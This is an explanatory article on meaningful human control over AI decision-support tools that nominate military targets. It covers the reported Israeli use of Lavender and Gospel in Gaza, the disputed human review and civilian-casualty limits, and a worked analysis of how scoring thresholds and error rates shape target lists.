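# Human control standards and AI tools that recommend military targets

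## Targeting, decision support and the human control standard

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose people and objects to attack, decide how to attack them and carry out the attack. For much of this process, analysts sort through drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and phone records to establish who or what is a lawful target, and where. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work. The software combines the sources (data fusion), then proposes people or objects as targets and ranks them. Each proposed target is called a nomination, which a human reviewer approves or rejects.

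Several armies use AI decision support software for targeting. Nadibaidze's *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* describes how the US military's Maven Smart System highlights potential targets. It also describes how Ukrainian programs such as GIS Arta work out Russian positions from radar and drone data and share them with artillery units. Investigative reports have described Israel's use of the Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza.

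Governments at the United Nations have been debating autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets with no human step in between, for more than ten years. The standard of meaningful human control comes from that debate. It requires that the people responsible for an attack have enough information, time and authority for their control to be real and not only formal. Lawyers, governments and campaigners disagree about whether the standard also covers software that only recommends targets.

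### The targeting cycle

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle because the results of one attack feed into the plans for the next. National doctrines divide the cycle differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several of these divisions into four phases.

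In the first phase of the targeting cycle, commanders and their superiors decide what the use of force should achieve, and therefore which kinds of target to look for. In the second phase, staff identify and list particular targets and match each one with a suitable means of attack. Here people decide who or what goes on the list, on what evidence and in what order. During mission execution, the third phase, forces locate the person or object, and someone with the authority decides whether to attack, wait or call the attack off. In the last phase, assessment, analysts judge what the strike achieved and what damage it did, and commanders decide whether to strike again. The narrower sequence from detecting one target to striking it and assessing the strike is called the kill chain.

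In practice the phases overlap, and later ones can feed back into earlier ones. Armed forces use force against a target only during mission execution, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three phases. A pilot who bombs a building on a target list relies on an analyst's earlier judgement that the building was a military objective. Software used only to prepare the list can therefore have a large influence on what the pilot hits, even though it doesn't control a weapon.

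### Decision-support tools

A decision-support tool assists with a decision that a human formally makes. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three functions: describing a situation by filtering and flagging important information, predicting events such as enemy troop movements, and recommending targets or courses of action. A tool may perform only one of these functions or all three.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) compares two kinds of tool in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, its observations on a 2024 report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. A descriptive tool might classify a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A more ambitious one might predict with 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and recommend long-range artillery as the best response. The second output combines an identification, a judgement of danger and a choice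 of weapon, which a person might have worked on separately in an older process. The ICRC takes up Holland Michel's concern that merging these steps could leave the human able only to approve or reject the plan.

Decision-support tools are older than modern AI. Traditional ones follow rules that programmers wrote, and they always give the same output for the same input. Tools that use machine learning derive their own rules from examples. Such a tool may identify an object as a missile because it resembles objects labelled "missile" in its training data. According to Blanchard and Bruun, reported systems apply a similar method to people by comparing someone's daily pattern of life with those of suspected targets, and a correlation can be enough to nominate that person as a target. Machine learning can handle problems too complicated to write down as rules, but according to the ICRC, users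 find it harder to understand why the tool gave a particular answer, and the tool can fail in ways that testers did not anticipate. In war, the enemy also deliberately changes its behaviour, so training data quickly go out of date.

There is a serious case for these tools. They can search more data than any team of analysts could read, and they leave people more time for harder judgements. The law of war obliges commanders to assess information from all available sources, and the ICRC accepts that well-designed tools may help them do so. Some commentators also expect the tools to improve estimates of civilian harm, for example by mapping critical infrastructure around a target.

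### How autonomous weapons differ

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. People set a target profile in advance and the weapon matches it against what its sensors detect, so the user does not choose the particular target. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) gives the example of Israel's Harpy NG, a munition that can circle over an area for up to nine hours, searching for enemy radars and attacking them without human approval. An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI, and some definitions include landmines.

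The two kinds of system reach different parts of the targeting cycle. The comparison below follows Blanchard and Bruun.

| Phase | Decision-support tool | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Mostly an aspiration in 2025; wargaming software may have an indirect influence | No role |
| Finding and listing targets | Nominates and ranks targets, helps choose weapons, may estimate civilian harm | No role, though people may define its target profile beforehand |
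| Mission execution | Tracks targets, reports their location, compares courses of action | Identifies, selects and attacks targets |
| Assessment | Helps estimate damage and prepare reports after the attack | No role |

Errors also lead to harm differently in autonomous weapons and decision-support tools. An autonomous weapon that classifies a civilian as a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it. A decision-support tool that makes the same error produces a false nomination, meaning the nominated person or object is not a lawful target, and harm follows only if a human believes the output and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons have therefore concentrated on limiting the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and on ways to shut the weapon down. With a decision-support tool, much more depends on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore its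 output.

The boundary is less firm than it appears in the table. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category can depend on its configuration and the orders under which people use it. They also describe experimental programmes that connect decision-support software directly to fire control, so that the software cues the weapon for the human user.

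Diplomats have defined autonomous weapons by their capabilities. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons provisionally characterizes such a weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. According to an unofficial, machine-made UN transcript from the end of the group's three-year mandate, its chair explained that a later version of the wording depends on what a system can do, not what its designers intended. A system still counts if personnel give it a category of targets and it chooses among them, which the chair distinguished from giving it a particular formation that personnel have identified themselves. On that approach, a Patriot battery would seem to qualify even while its crew keeps it in manual mode, but a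 program that writes target lists and has no weapon attached would not, even if people give the list little thought.

### The rules that bind the attacker

Three rules of the law of war matter most for targeting, and the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI confirm that they apply whatever technology an army uses. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. The duty of feasible precautions requires them to do what is practicable to verify a target and limit civilian harm. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

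These rules do not forbid the use of computers, but in the ICRC's view humans must make the legal determinations themselves, and a commander who relies solely on one tool's output to decide that an object is a lawful target probably has not met the obligation. For instance, an 85% confidence score that an object is a tank does not measure whether the harm to the family next door would be excessive.

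### Meaningful human control

The British organization Article 36, which campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and brought it into the UN debate. One reason it caught on was that governments could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. As Amoroso and Tamburrini recount, Britain's defence ministry reserved the term for machines that understand higher-level intent, which no existing weapon does. The US definition covered any weapon that could select and engage targets without further intervention, including defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome that few people object to. With a requirement of human control, delegates could discuss what people must do without first defining autonomy.

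Article 36 (2016) bases its argument for the standard on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that it is not enough for a human to press a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, if the person does so "without cognitive clarity or awareness". Amoroso and Tamburrini call this kind of control perfunctory. Article 36 was writing about autonomous weapons, but the second premise is the important one for decision support, because the person pressing the button has much the same job as a reviewer who approves a nomination.

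Article 36 also proposed four elements of meaningful human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, how the technology works and where it will operate. A human must exercise judgement and act in time, and be able to intervene later. The commander and the wider system that supplies the technology and information must both be accountable. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes's briefing paper for the same round of UN talks in 2016, divides these requirements into three stages, with armies building control into design and training, exercising it during attacks and enforcing it through accountability afterwards.

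The words "individual attacks" also matter because the law of war requires judgements about each attack. Article 36 feared that autonomy would stretch the meaning of "attack". If an army could treat a long operation across a city as one attack, a commander might approve it on its expected overall result even though it contained many unlawful strikes. The Dutch government has taken a more permissive view, under which commanders exercise sufficient control when they plan. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this works only for targets that planners know about in advance, and that it leaves the weapon unrestrained once it is in use. Decision support adds another difficulty, because the software nominates targets during the planning that is supposed to provide human control.

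*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, gave three reasons for requiring meaningful human control: it would help armies comply with the law, make it easier to hold someone accountable and protect human dignity. Amoroso and Tamburrini derive a task for the human from each. Someone has to catch the machine's errors before they harm civilians, someone has to be answerable if the attack is a crime, and a moral agent has to make the decision to kill. A person who approves an attack without reviewing it might meet the need for someone answerable, but could hardly catch errors or make the decision as a moral agent.

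Governments have not written the standard into a treaty. The *Rolling text* instead uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the choice between the two phrases as secondary. Article 36 regards both as shorthand that needs specific rules to give it content, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. In November 2026, opposition from states including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Delegates gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument and left its legal form open. Nadibaidze explains that decision-support tools are not a formal topic of these talks because in theory a human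 makes the decision.

That theory depends on how people behave when they use these tools. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when contrary evidence is available. The ICRC considers over-reliance especially likely when the output fits what the user already expected, and Amoroso and Tamburrini report that the bias grows when a person's only role is to override decisions a machine has already made. People can also distrust a tool that is right. In Blanchard and Bruun's worst case, an operator passively approves whatever appears, so a decision-support tool works in practice as an autonomous weapon. This operator formally had the power to refuse every nomination, which leaves open whether approving a machine's list is enough to put the attack under human control.

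## How Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems produce target lists

The most detailed public accounts of people approving machine-generated target lists come from Israel's war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Reporters have described three programs that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in the war. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other objects as targets. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants. "Where's Daddy?" tracks people already on a list and alerts an officer when they arrive home. The IDF confirms that it uses Gospel and Lavender but rejects much of this description, especially the idea that either program chooses targets.

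Most of the detail about Lavender and Gospel comes from anonymous sources. Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had worked with such programs during the war. The Guardian's *The Machine Did It Coldly* relies on the same six officers, so it doesn't independently confirm their account. The Washington Post's *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) draws on documents and more than a dozen people, many of them also anonymous. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully check such reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

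### A shortage of targets

Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, had long kept a "target bank" with the exact locations of militants and their infrastructure. People familiar with it told The Washington Post that analysts had to confirm their findings with at least two independent sources, and that a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate each target. The process was slow, and in earlier operations the air force ran out of targets. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in 2021, had written a book under a pen name that described people as a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. He proposed using machine learning to remove it.

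Aviv Kochavi, who led the IDF until 2023, said in an interview that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day. If both figures are right, output rose more than 700-fold. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, estimated that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days and that Gospel might produce about 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is 50 to 120 times the officers' rate. Neither estimate measures whether the evidence behind each target was as good as before.

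Political demand for targets was also high. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. Told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the IDF said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That total includes targets from the old bank, and it doesn't show how many were first nominated by a machine.

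### How Gospel nominates buildings

Gospel combines the results of hundreds of smaller prediction programs. Each searches a shared store of intelligence, which soldiers call "the pool", for particular signs of military activity. According to The Washington Post, this material includes intercepted communications, satellite and drone images, social media and readings from underground seismic sensors. Engineers trained one program to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. A former officer said that such tools reduced a week of work to 30 minutes.

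An analyst queries Gospel and receives the coordinates of a suspected tunnel, rocket or other target. If the target passes the analyst's vetting, a senior officer adds it to the target bank.

*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024) describes much the same sequence: Gospel combines separate datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to research, the analyst must independently examine the basis of the suggestion, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target. Sources disagree about how closely people followed this procedure. In November 2023, +972 reported that Gospel generated targets "almost automatically", according to The Conversation, and quoted a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory".

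Senior commanders may know less about a nomination than the analyst does. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but former officials told The Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander who wanted to treat machine findings with extra caution could not have identified them from these reports.

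An internal audit found that some programs for processing Arabic misunderstood slang. Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. After the 2021 fighting in Gaza, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US think tank, reported that the system had data on what was a target but lacked data on what was not, because analysts had discarded the material they rejected. This left few examples of innocent objects for the system to learn from. The institute's vice-president hoped that Israel had since corrected the problem.

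### How Lavender scores people

By Abraham's account, engineers gave Lavender information about people whom the IDF already considered members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the program learned which characteristics they had in common. It then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every person a score from 1 to 100. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target.

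Three people familiar with the program similarly told The Washington Post that a person's score could rise if he was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed his address or phone number, or was named in Hamas files. Some of these signs have ordinary explanations, particularly in a war, when many people flee their homes and lose or share phones.

Four of Abraham's six sources said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. One of the four, a senior officer identified as B., said this was the peak and that the number varied with the threshold for marking someone. At first, officers used the program only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred nominations and judged 90% of them accurate, the army approved its sweeping use. From then on, the sources said, they had to treat a Lavender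 nomination much like an order and did not have to look at the intelligence behind it.

The officers also said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communications resembled those of militants. They said it also flagged people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. A source who had worked with the data science team said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry. Training on such people would make the program more likely to mistake other civilians for militants.

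In its April 2024 response to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and added in June that a person's inclusion in the database could not be the sole basis for an attack.

The IDF's denial that it uses prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, a "Colonel Yoav", described a program that found "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants. The colonel said "we rank the results and determine the threshold", and stressed that people made the final decisions. Abraham, who obtained footage and slides of the lecture, does not report that the colonel mentioned Lavender by name. The IDF could therefore mean that Lavender only stores the data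 and another program produces the scores, but this would still contradict its broader statement that it uses no such system.

### From a name to a family home

Lavender's scores identified people, but officers also needed a location for each strike. Abraham's sources said that Israel's surveillance systems could automatically link people in Gaza to their family homes. Officers copied names from Lavender's lists into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", which followed thousands of people at once. When a tracked person entered the family home, a targeting officer received an alert and marked the house for bombing.

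Errors could build up from one step to the next. Lavender might be wrong about the person, and the tracking could follow the wrong person if a militant had given his phone to a son or brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of this second kind. According to the article, on several occasions the target was not in the house when the bomb struck because officers had not verified his location in real time.

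Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision. This administrative step on a computer made each of these people liable to attack the next time he went home.

The IDF denies having had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also blames Hamas for placing fighters and military equipment among civilians. Its June 2024 statement discusses Gospel and Lavender but does not mention "Where's Daddy?".

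### How long people spent on a nomination

B. told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender nominated, and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, which he could usually tell from the person's voice. The armed wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably an error. After that, the only remaining step before an attack was to examine the likely civilian harm. B. said he had "zero added value as a human". Checking the target's sex could not detect a civilian man whom Lavender had scored wrongly.

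The IDF's written procedure is much more demanding than the practice some officers describe. According to the IDF, a trained analyst identifies every target after examining the intelligence independently, an authorized intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF's statement is evidence of what the rules required, but it gives no figures for how long reviews took or how many nominations analysts rejected, so it cannot refute officers who say that colleagues skipped the work.

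A later Washington Post investigation by Dwoskin found that vetting a nomination from Gospel or Lavender could take anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite it in a footnote in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how West Point cadets use algorithmic advice. They conclude that the initial reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

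The investigation only partly supports this conclusion. Three minutes is nine times as long as 20 seconds, and five hours would allow a serious inquiry. But The Washington Post also reported that the IDF relaxed its checks at the start of the war, requiring one piece of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction instead of two. An intelligence officer said poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another source said the only corroboration required at certain times was that the target was male, which matches B.'s account. This source accepted halving the work during a war but objected that "sometimes they cut all the work".

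The two figures may also measure different things. B. described a single check on suspected junior militants, while the longer range covers nominations from both programs. Some analysts may well have spent hours on a building or a senior commander while B. spent seconds on a suspected junior militant.

The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the "target factory". If all of them had vetted nominations for 12 hours a day, they could have spent three minutes on each of 37,000 people in about half a day, or five hours on each in about seven weeks. Careful review of a list that size was therefore feasible, but not at the pace the officers describe.

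### Permitted civilian deaths

Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. It authorized killing more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander on several occasions. B. recalled that the limit for junior militants fell from 15 to five after a week and later rose again. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organization that collects soldiers' testimony, also gave The Washington Post a figure of about 15 for a low-level Hamas member. Mimran said that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant.

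The IDF replies that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for every strike, and forbid approving strikes by category. The law requires commanders to judge proportionality for each attack. If the officers are right, a standing allowance replaced much of that judgement for thousands of people at once.

Software also supplied some of the estimates of harm. One soldier described to The Washington Post how this worked in a bombing campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts used the phones connected to a nearby cell tower to estimate how many people were in a district, then divided that number by how many normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, the program showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. If 4,000 people normally live in a district and an estimated 1,000 remain, the light is green, even though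 a building with 40 residents could still be full. The count also missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off or out of power.

The IDF told the newspaper that its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm and made the process more accurate. Better data could make a single strike more accurate and less harmful to civilians, but the total harm also depends on how many strikes the army carries out and how many civilian deaths it accepts in each.

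### Investigations since 2024

In February 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation based on internal documents, data and interviews with current and former Israeli officials and company employees. The story, carried by Fortune (2025), reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose sharply after October 2023, and described how faulty data or flawed algorithms could lead to wrong targets. Later that year, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened an inquiry and cut off the unit's access to these services in September. The inquiry covered the use of Microsoft's own products and did not settle how officers used Lavender.

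The largest new body of testimony is in *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary produced by the Guardian and named after the Israeli army's acronym for collateral damage. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel and on earlier reporting. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, argue that their film shows that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. Abraham also wrote the original Lavender article, so the film adds witnesses but is not a fully independent check on that article.

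The IDF disputes the film's allegations, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026). *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (Zlochin, 2026) argues that the film misrepresents a system designed to minimize casualties, and doubts that the film's witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. That doubt is a reasonable challenge to an intelligence officer's claims about why commanders adopted a policy, but a weaker challenge to an officer's account of his own work.

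In its genocide case against Israel in The Hague, South Africa questions whether software made crucial decisions about bombing targets, according to The Washington Post. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds that Lavender violates humanitarian law. A legal analysis of a secret system depends on reports about it, so it cannot resolve the factual disputes. Records of individual nominations, scores and review times could resolve them, but the IDF has not released these records. In October 2026, the IDF updated its 2024 statement and maintained that people identify the targets and commanders approve the strikes.

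In the table below, "documented" means the IDF or one of its senior officers has described something on the record. "Alleged" means the claim rests mainly on anonymous testimony.

| Subject | Documented | Alleged | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel | Fuses data and suggests objects to analysts | Produces targets "almost automatically" | How thoroughly analysts examined its nominations |
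| Lavender | Holds data on suspected militants; a colonel described a program that ranks people | Scored almost everyone in Gaza and marked up to 37,000 people | The IDF denies that it predicts who is a militant |
| "Where's Daddy?" | Not mentioned in the IDF's June 2024 statement | Alerted officers when listed people entered their homes | The IDF denies a policy of mass killing in homes |
| Rate of production | Kochavi's figures of 50 targets a year before and 100 a day after | Superiors constantly pressed officers for more targets | How many targets attacked began as machine nominations |
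| Human review | Rules require an analyst's examination, an officer's approval and a commander's decision | 20 seconds and a check for men in one account; three minutes to five hours in another | How often people followed the rules |
| Civilian deaths | Rules require an assessment of each strike | Limits of 15 or 20 per junior militant and over 100 for some commanders | Whether fixed limits replaced individual assessments |

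## Thresholds and error tolerances as targeting decisions

A program that scores people produces a target list only after someone chooses a threshold. B., the senior officer who described Lavender to Abraham, said that on days when nobody scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold made more people potential targets before any reviewer saw their names, even if they had done nothing new.

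Reviewers can remove names from the list but do not see people who score below the threshold, so the threshold limits whom they can approve for attack. It also affects how many of the names they see are listed by mistake.

### A worked example

A program that searches for fighters can err by nominating someone who is not a fighter, which is called a false positive, or by missing someone who is. A true positive is a fighter whom the program nominates. Sensitivity is the share of fighters whom the program nominates, and specificity is the share of non-fighters whom it leaves off the list. Precision is the share of nominations that are correct. The base rate is the share of fighters among everyone screened.

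In a hypothetical population of 500,000 people, 25,000 are fighters and the rest are civilians, a base rate of 5%. At a high threshold, the program has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, so it nominates 20,000 of the fighters and 4,750 of the 475,000 civilians. Someone then lowers the threshold, and sensitivity rises to 92% while specificity falls to 96%.

| | High threshold | Low threshold | Difference |
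|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters nominated | 20,000 | 23,000 | +3,000 |
| Civilians nominated | 4,750 | 19,000 | +14,250 |
| Names on the list | 24,750 | 42,000 | +17,250 |
| Fighters missed | 5,000 | 2,000 | −3,000 |
| Precision | 81% | 55% | 17% among the added names |

Specificity falls by only three percentage points, but the program now nominates 4% of civilians instead of 1%, so false nominations quadruple. Because civilians outnumber fighters by 19 to 1, the list gains far more civilians than fighters. Overall accuracy, the share of all 500,000 people whom the program classifies correctly, falls only from 98% to 96%, and a program that nominated nobody would still be 95% accurate.

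The lower threshold also gives reviewers 70% more names to check, so the same staff can spend about 40% less time on each. The share of false nominations rises from about one in five to nearly one in two. Reviewers would have to catch three-quarters of the 19,000 false nominations to get back to 4,750.

Precision also depends on the base rate. If only 5,000 of the 500,000 people were fighters, the program at its high threshold would nominate 4,000 fighters and 4,950 civilians, and precision would fall from 81% to 45%. The problem is worse when a program searches a very large population for a few people. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe Skynet, a US National Security Agency program that reportedly scored people in Pakistan from their phone records to find couriers for terrorist groups. They add that it was probably only one part of the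 process of identifying targets. If such a program screened 10 million people to find 1,000 couriers, a specificity of 99.9% would still produce about 10,000 false nominations, and precision could not exceed about 9%.

### The cost of each error

A lower threshold is not necessarily a mistake. A missed fighter may go on to kill soldiers or civilians, and a commander may accept more false nominations to prevent that. Decision theory offers a way to state the trade-off. Let p be the probability that a person is a fighter, C_FP the cost of a false nomination and C_FN the cost of missing a fighter. Nominating the person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving the person off the list has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Nominating is the less costly choice when

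(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a false nomination is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9, and if the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. Anyone who sets the threshold at 0.8 is therefore treating a false nomination as four times as bad as a miss, whether or not they have thought about it that way.

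The worked example also implies a ratio, because lowering the threshold identifies 3,000 more fighters and adds 14,250 false nominations, or 4.75 for each extra fighter. This is worthwhile only if missing a fighter is at least 4.75 times as bad as nominating a civilian. A commander might hesitate to sign an order stating this ratio, but choosing the lower threshold has the same effect.

A false nomination does less harm on average if a reviewer is likely to catch it. Suppose that attacking a civilian is four times as bad as missing a fighter, and that reviewers reject three out of every four civilians on the list without rejecting any fighters. A false nomination is then, on average, only as bad as a miss, and the formula gives a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.8. The reasoning fails if reviewers relax their checks because they believe the program is accurate, since the engineers would have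 chosen the lower threshold on the assumption that reviewers would catch most false nominations.

The formula shows what value judgments a threshold implies, but not whether the threshold is lawful. It also treats every false nomination as equally harmful. The harm actually depends on what happens next, and it is much greater if the army plans to bomb the person's home while the family is inside.

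### Scores that are not probabilities

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, which means about 80% of the people who score 0.8 are fighters. Lavender's reported scale of 1 to 100 looks like a percentage, but Abraham's sources do not describe anyone calibrating it. A score of 80 may mean only that a person resembles known militants more closely than someone who scores 70.

A program's scores can differ widely from the true probabilities when its training data contain a different mix of people from the population it scores. Suppose engineers train a program on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, and its scores are calibrated for that mix. A score of 0.8 then means that a fighter is four times as likely as a civilian to have data like this person's. In a population where civilians outnumber fighters by 19 to 1, the odds that this person is a fighter are 4 to 19, a probability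 of about 17%. A commander who chose 0.8 as a cautious threshold would nominate some people who are probably civilians.

Engineers can correct for a known base rate, but other problems are harder to fix. The ICRC points out that it is difficult to ensure that training and test data represent the data a tool will process in use. For example, changing phones may stop distinguishing militants from civilians once war makes many civilians do it too. Another source said that Lavender's training data labelled civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. With such labels, even a perfectly calibrated score gives the probability that a person belongs to a wider group that includes those workers.

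Uncalibrated scores can still help analysts decide whom to investigate first, because this requires only a rough ranking. To choose a threshold for attacks, engineers would need to investigate a sample of people who score near it, count how many are fighters, and repeat the check whenever the program or the population changes.

### What "90% accurate" measured at Lavender

The 90% figure comes from the check that reportedly led the army to approve sweeping use of Lavender. Only anonymous officers have described this check, and the IDF denies that Lavender predicts who is a militant. Even if the officers remember the figure correctly, it measures less than it seems to.

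The checkers took a random sample of people whom Lavender had already selected, so the result is an estimate of precision. It does not measure how many militants the program missed or how accurate later steps were, such as finding the right phone and house. If Lavender were right about 90% of people and the tracking followed the right person 90% of the time, only 81% of strikes would be aimed at a correctly tracked militant.

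According to The Guardian, Unit 8200, which developed Lavender, also did the sampling and cross-checking. Its analysts may have known the intelligence better than anyone else, but they were checking their own unit's product. If they consulted the same phone records and files that Lavender used, they would tend to repeat its errors. Neither The Guardian nor Abraham describes the evidence the checkers used or how they treated doubtful cases.

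The result also depends on what counted as a correct answer. Abraham writes that the check measured affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its armed wing, since Hamas also ran Gaza's government. One source asked whether the term "operative" included someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or who had since left. B. said the definition was broader at some times than others, and that when it was broader the program nominated police officers and civil defence workers. If checkers accept a police officer as an operative, the nomination counts as a success, so measured precision can rise even as the list includes more civilians.

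The 10% error rate is also uncertain because it comes from a sample. The sources do not give the exact sample size, but if the checkers found 30 errors in 300 nominations, the standard error would be the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 300, or about 1.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval would be roughly 7% to 13%. For the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked, that would mean roughly 2,600 to 4,800 false nominations. A post published by the Lieber Institute at West Point similarly concludes from the 10% error rate that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

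That inference assumes that the sample represents all 37,000 names. This is doubtful because 37,000 was a peak and, according to B., the number varied with the threshold. If the army lowered the threshold after the check, the names it added were probably less reliable than those the checkers had sampled. In the worked example, a check at the high threshold would find 19% of nominations false, but 45% would be false at the lower threshold.

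Before the war, US and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, according to The Guardian. If 90% of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list were militants, it contained 33,300 militants, more than the highest estimate. The list also covered Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which may explain the difference. The estimates may also have been too low, or many people on the list may have been militants only under a broad definition.

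The timing of the check could also have made the program look more accurate than it was. The Guardian reports that Unit 8200 adjusted the program during the first weeks of the war, and Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang understand Abraham's account to mean that staff stopped checking samples once accuracy reached 90%. If the unit tested the program repeatedly and stopped at the first result of 90% or more, the program may have reached that threshold partly by luck. A program with a true precision of 88% has about a one in six chance of reaching 90% in a single sample of 300, but a better than even chance of doing so at least once in five such samples.

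A source told Abraham that the army treated mistakes "statistically", so officers could go ahead without being sure about a person because they knew the overall results were acceptable. But someone who barely exceeds the threshold is usually more likely to be a civilian than someone near the top of the list, so accuracy for the lowest-scoring names may be far below the 90% average. Another officer defended the practice on the grounds that in war there was no time to investigate every junior militant. Whether that justifies accepting more errors depends partly on how many there were.

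### Permitted civilian deaths as a second setting

Armies can also set a number of civilians that a strike may kill. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which officers may authorize a strike without higher approval. US forces used such values against Islamic State. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, said in 2021 that the value for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

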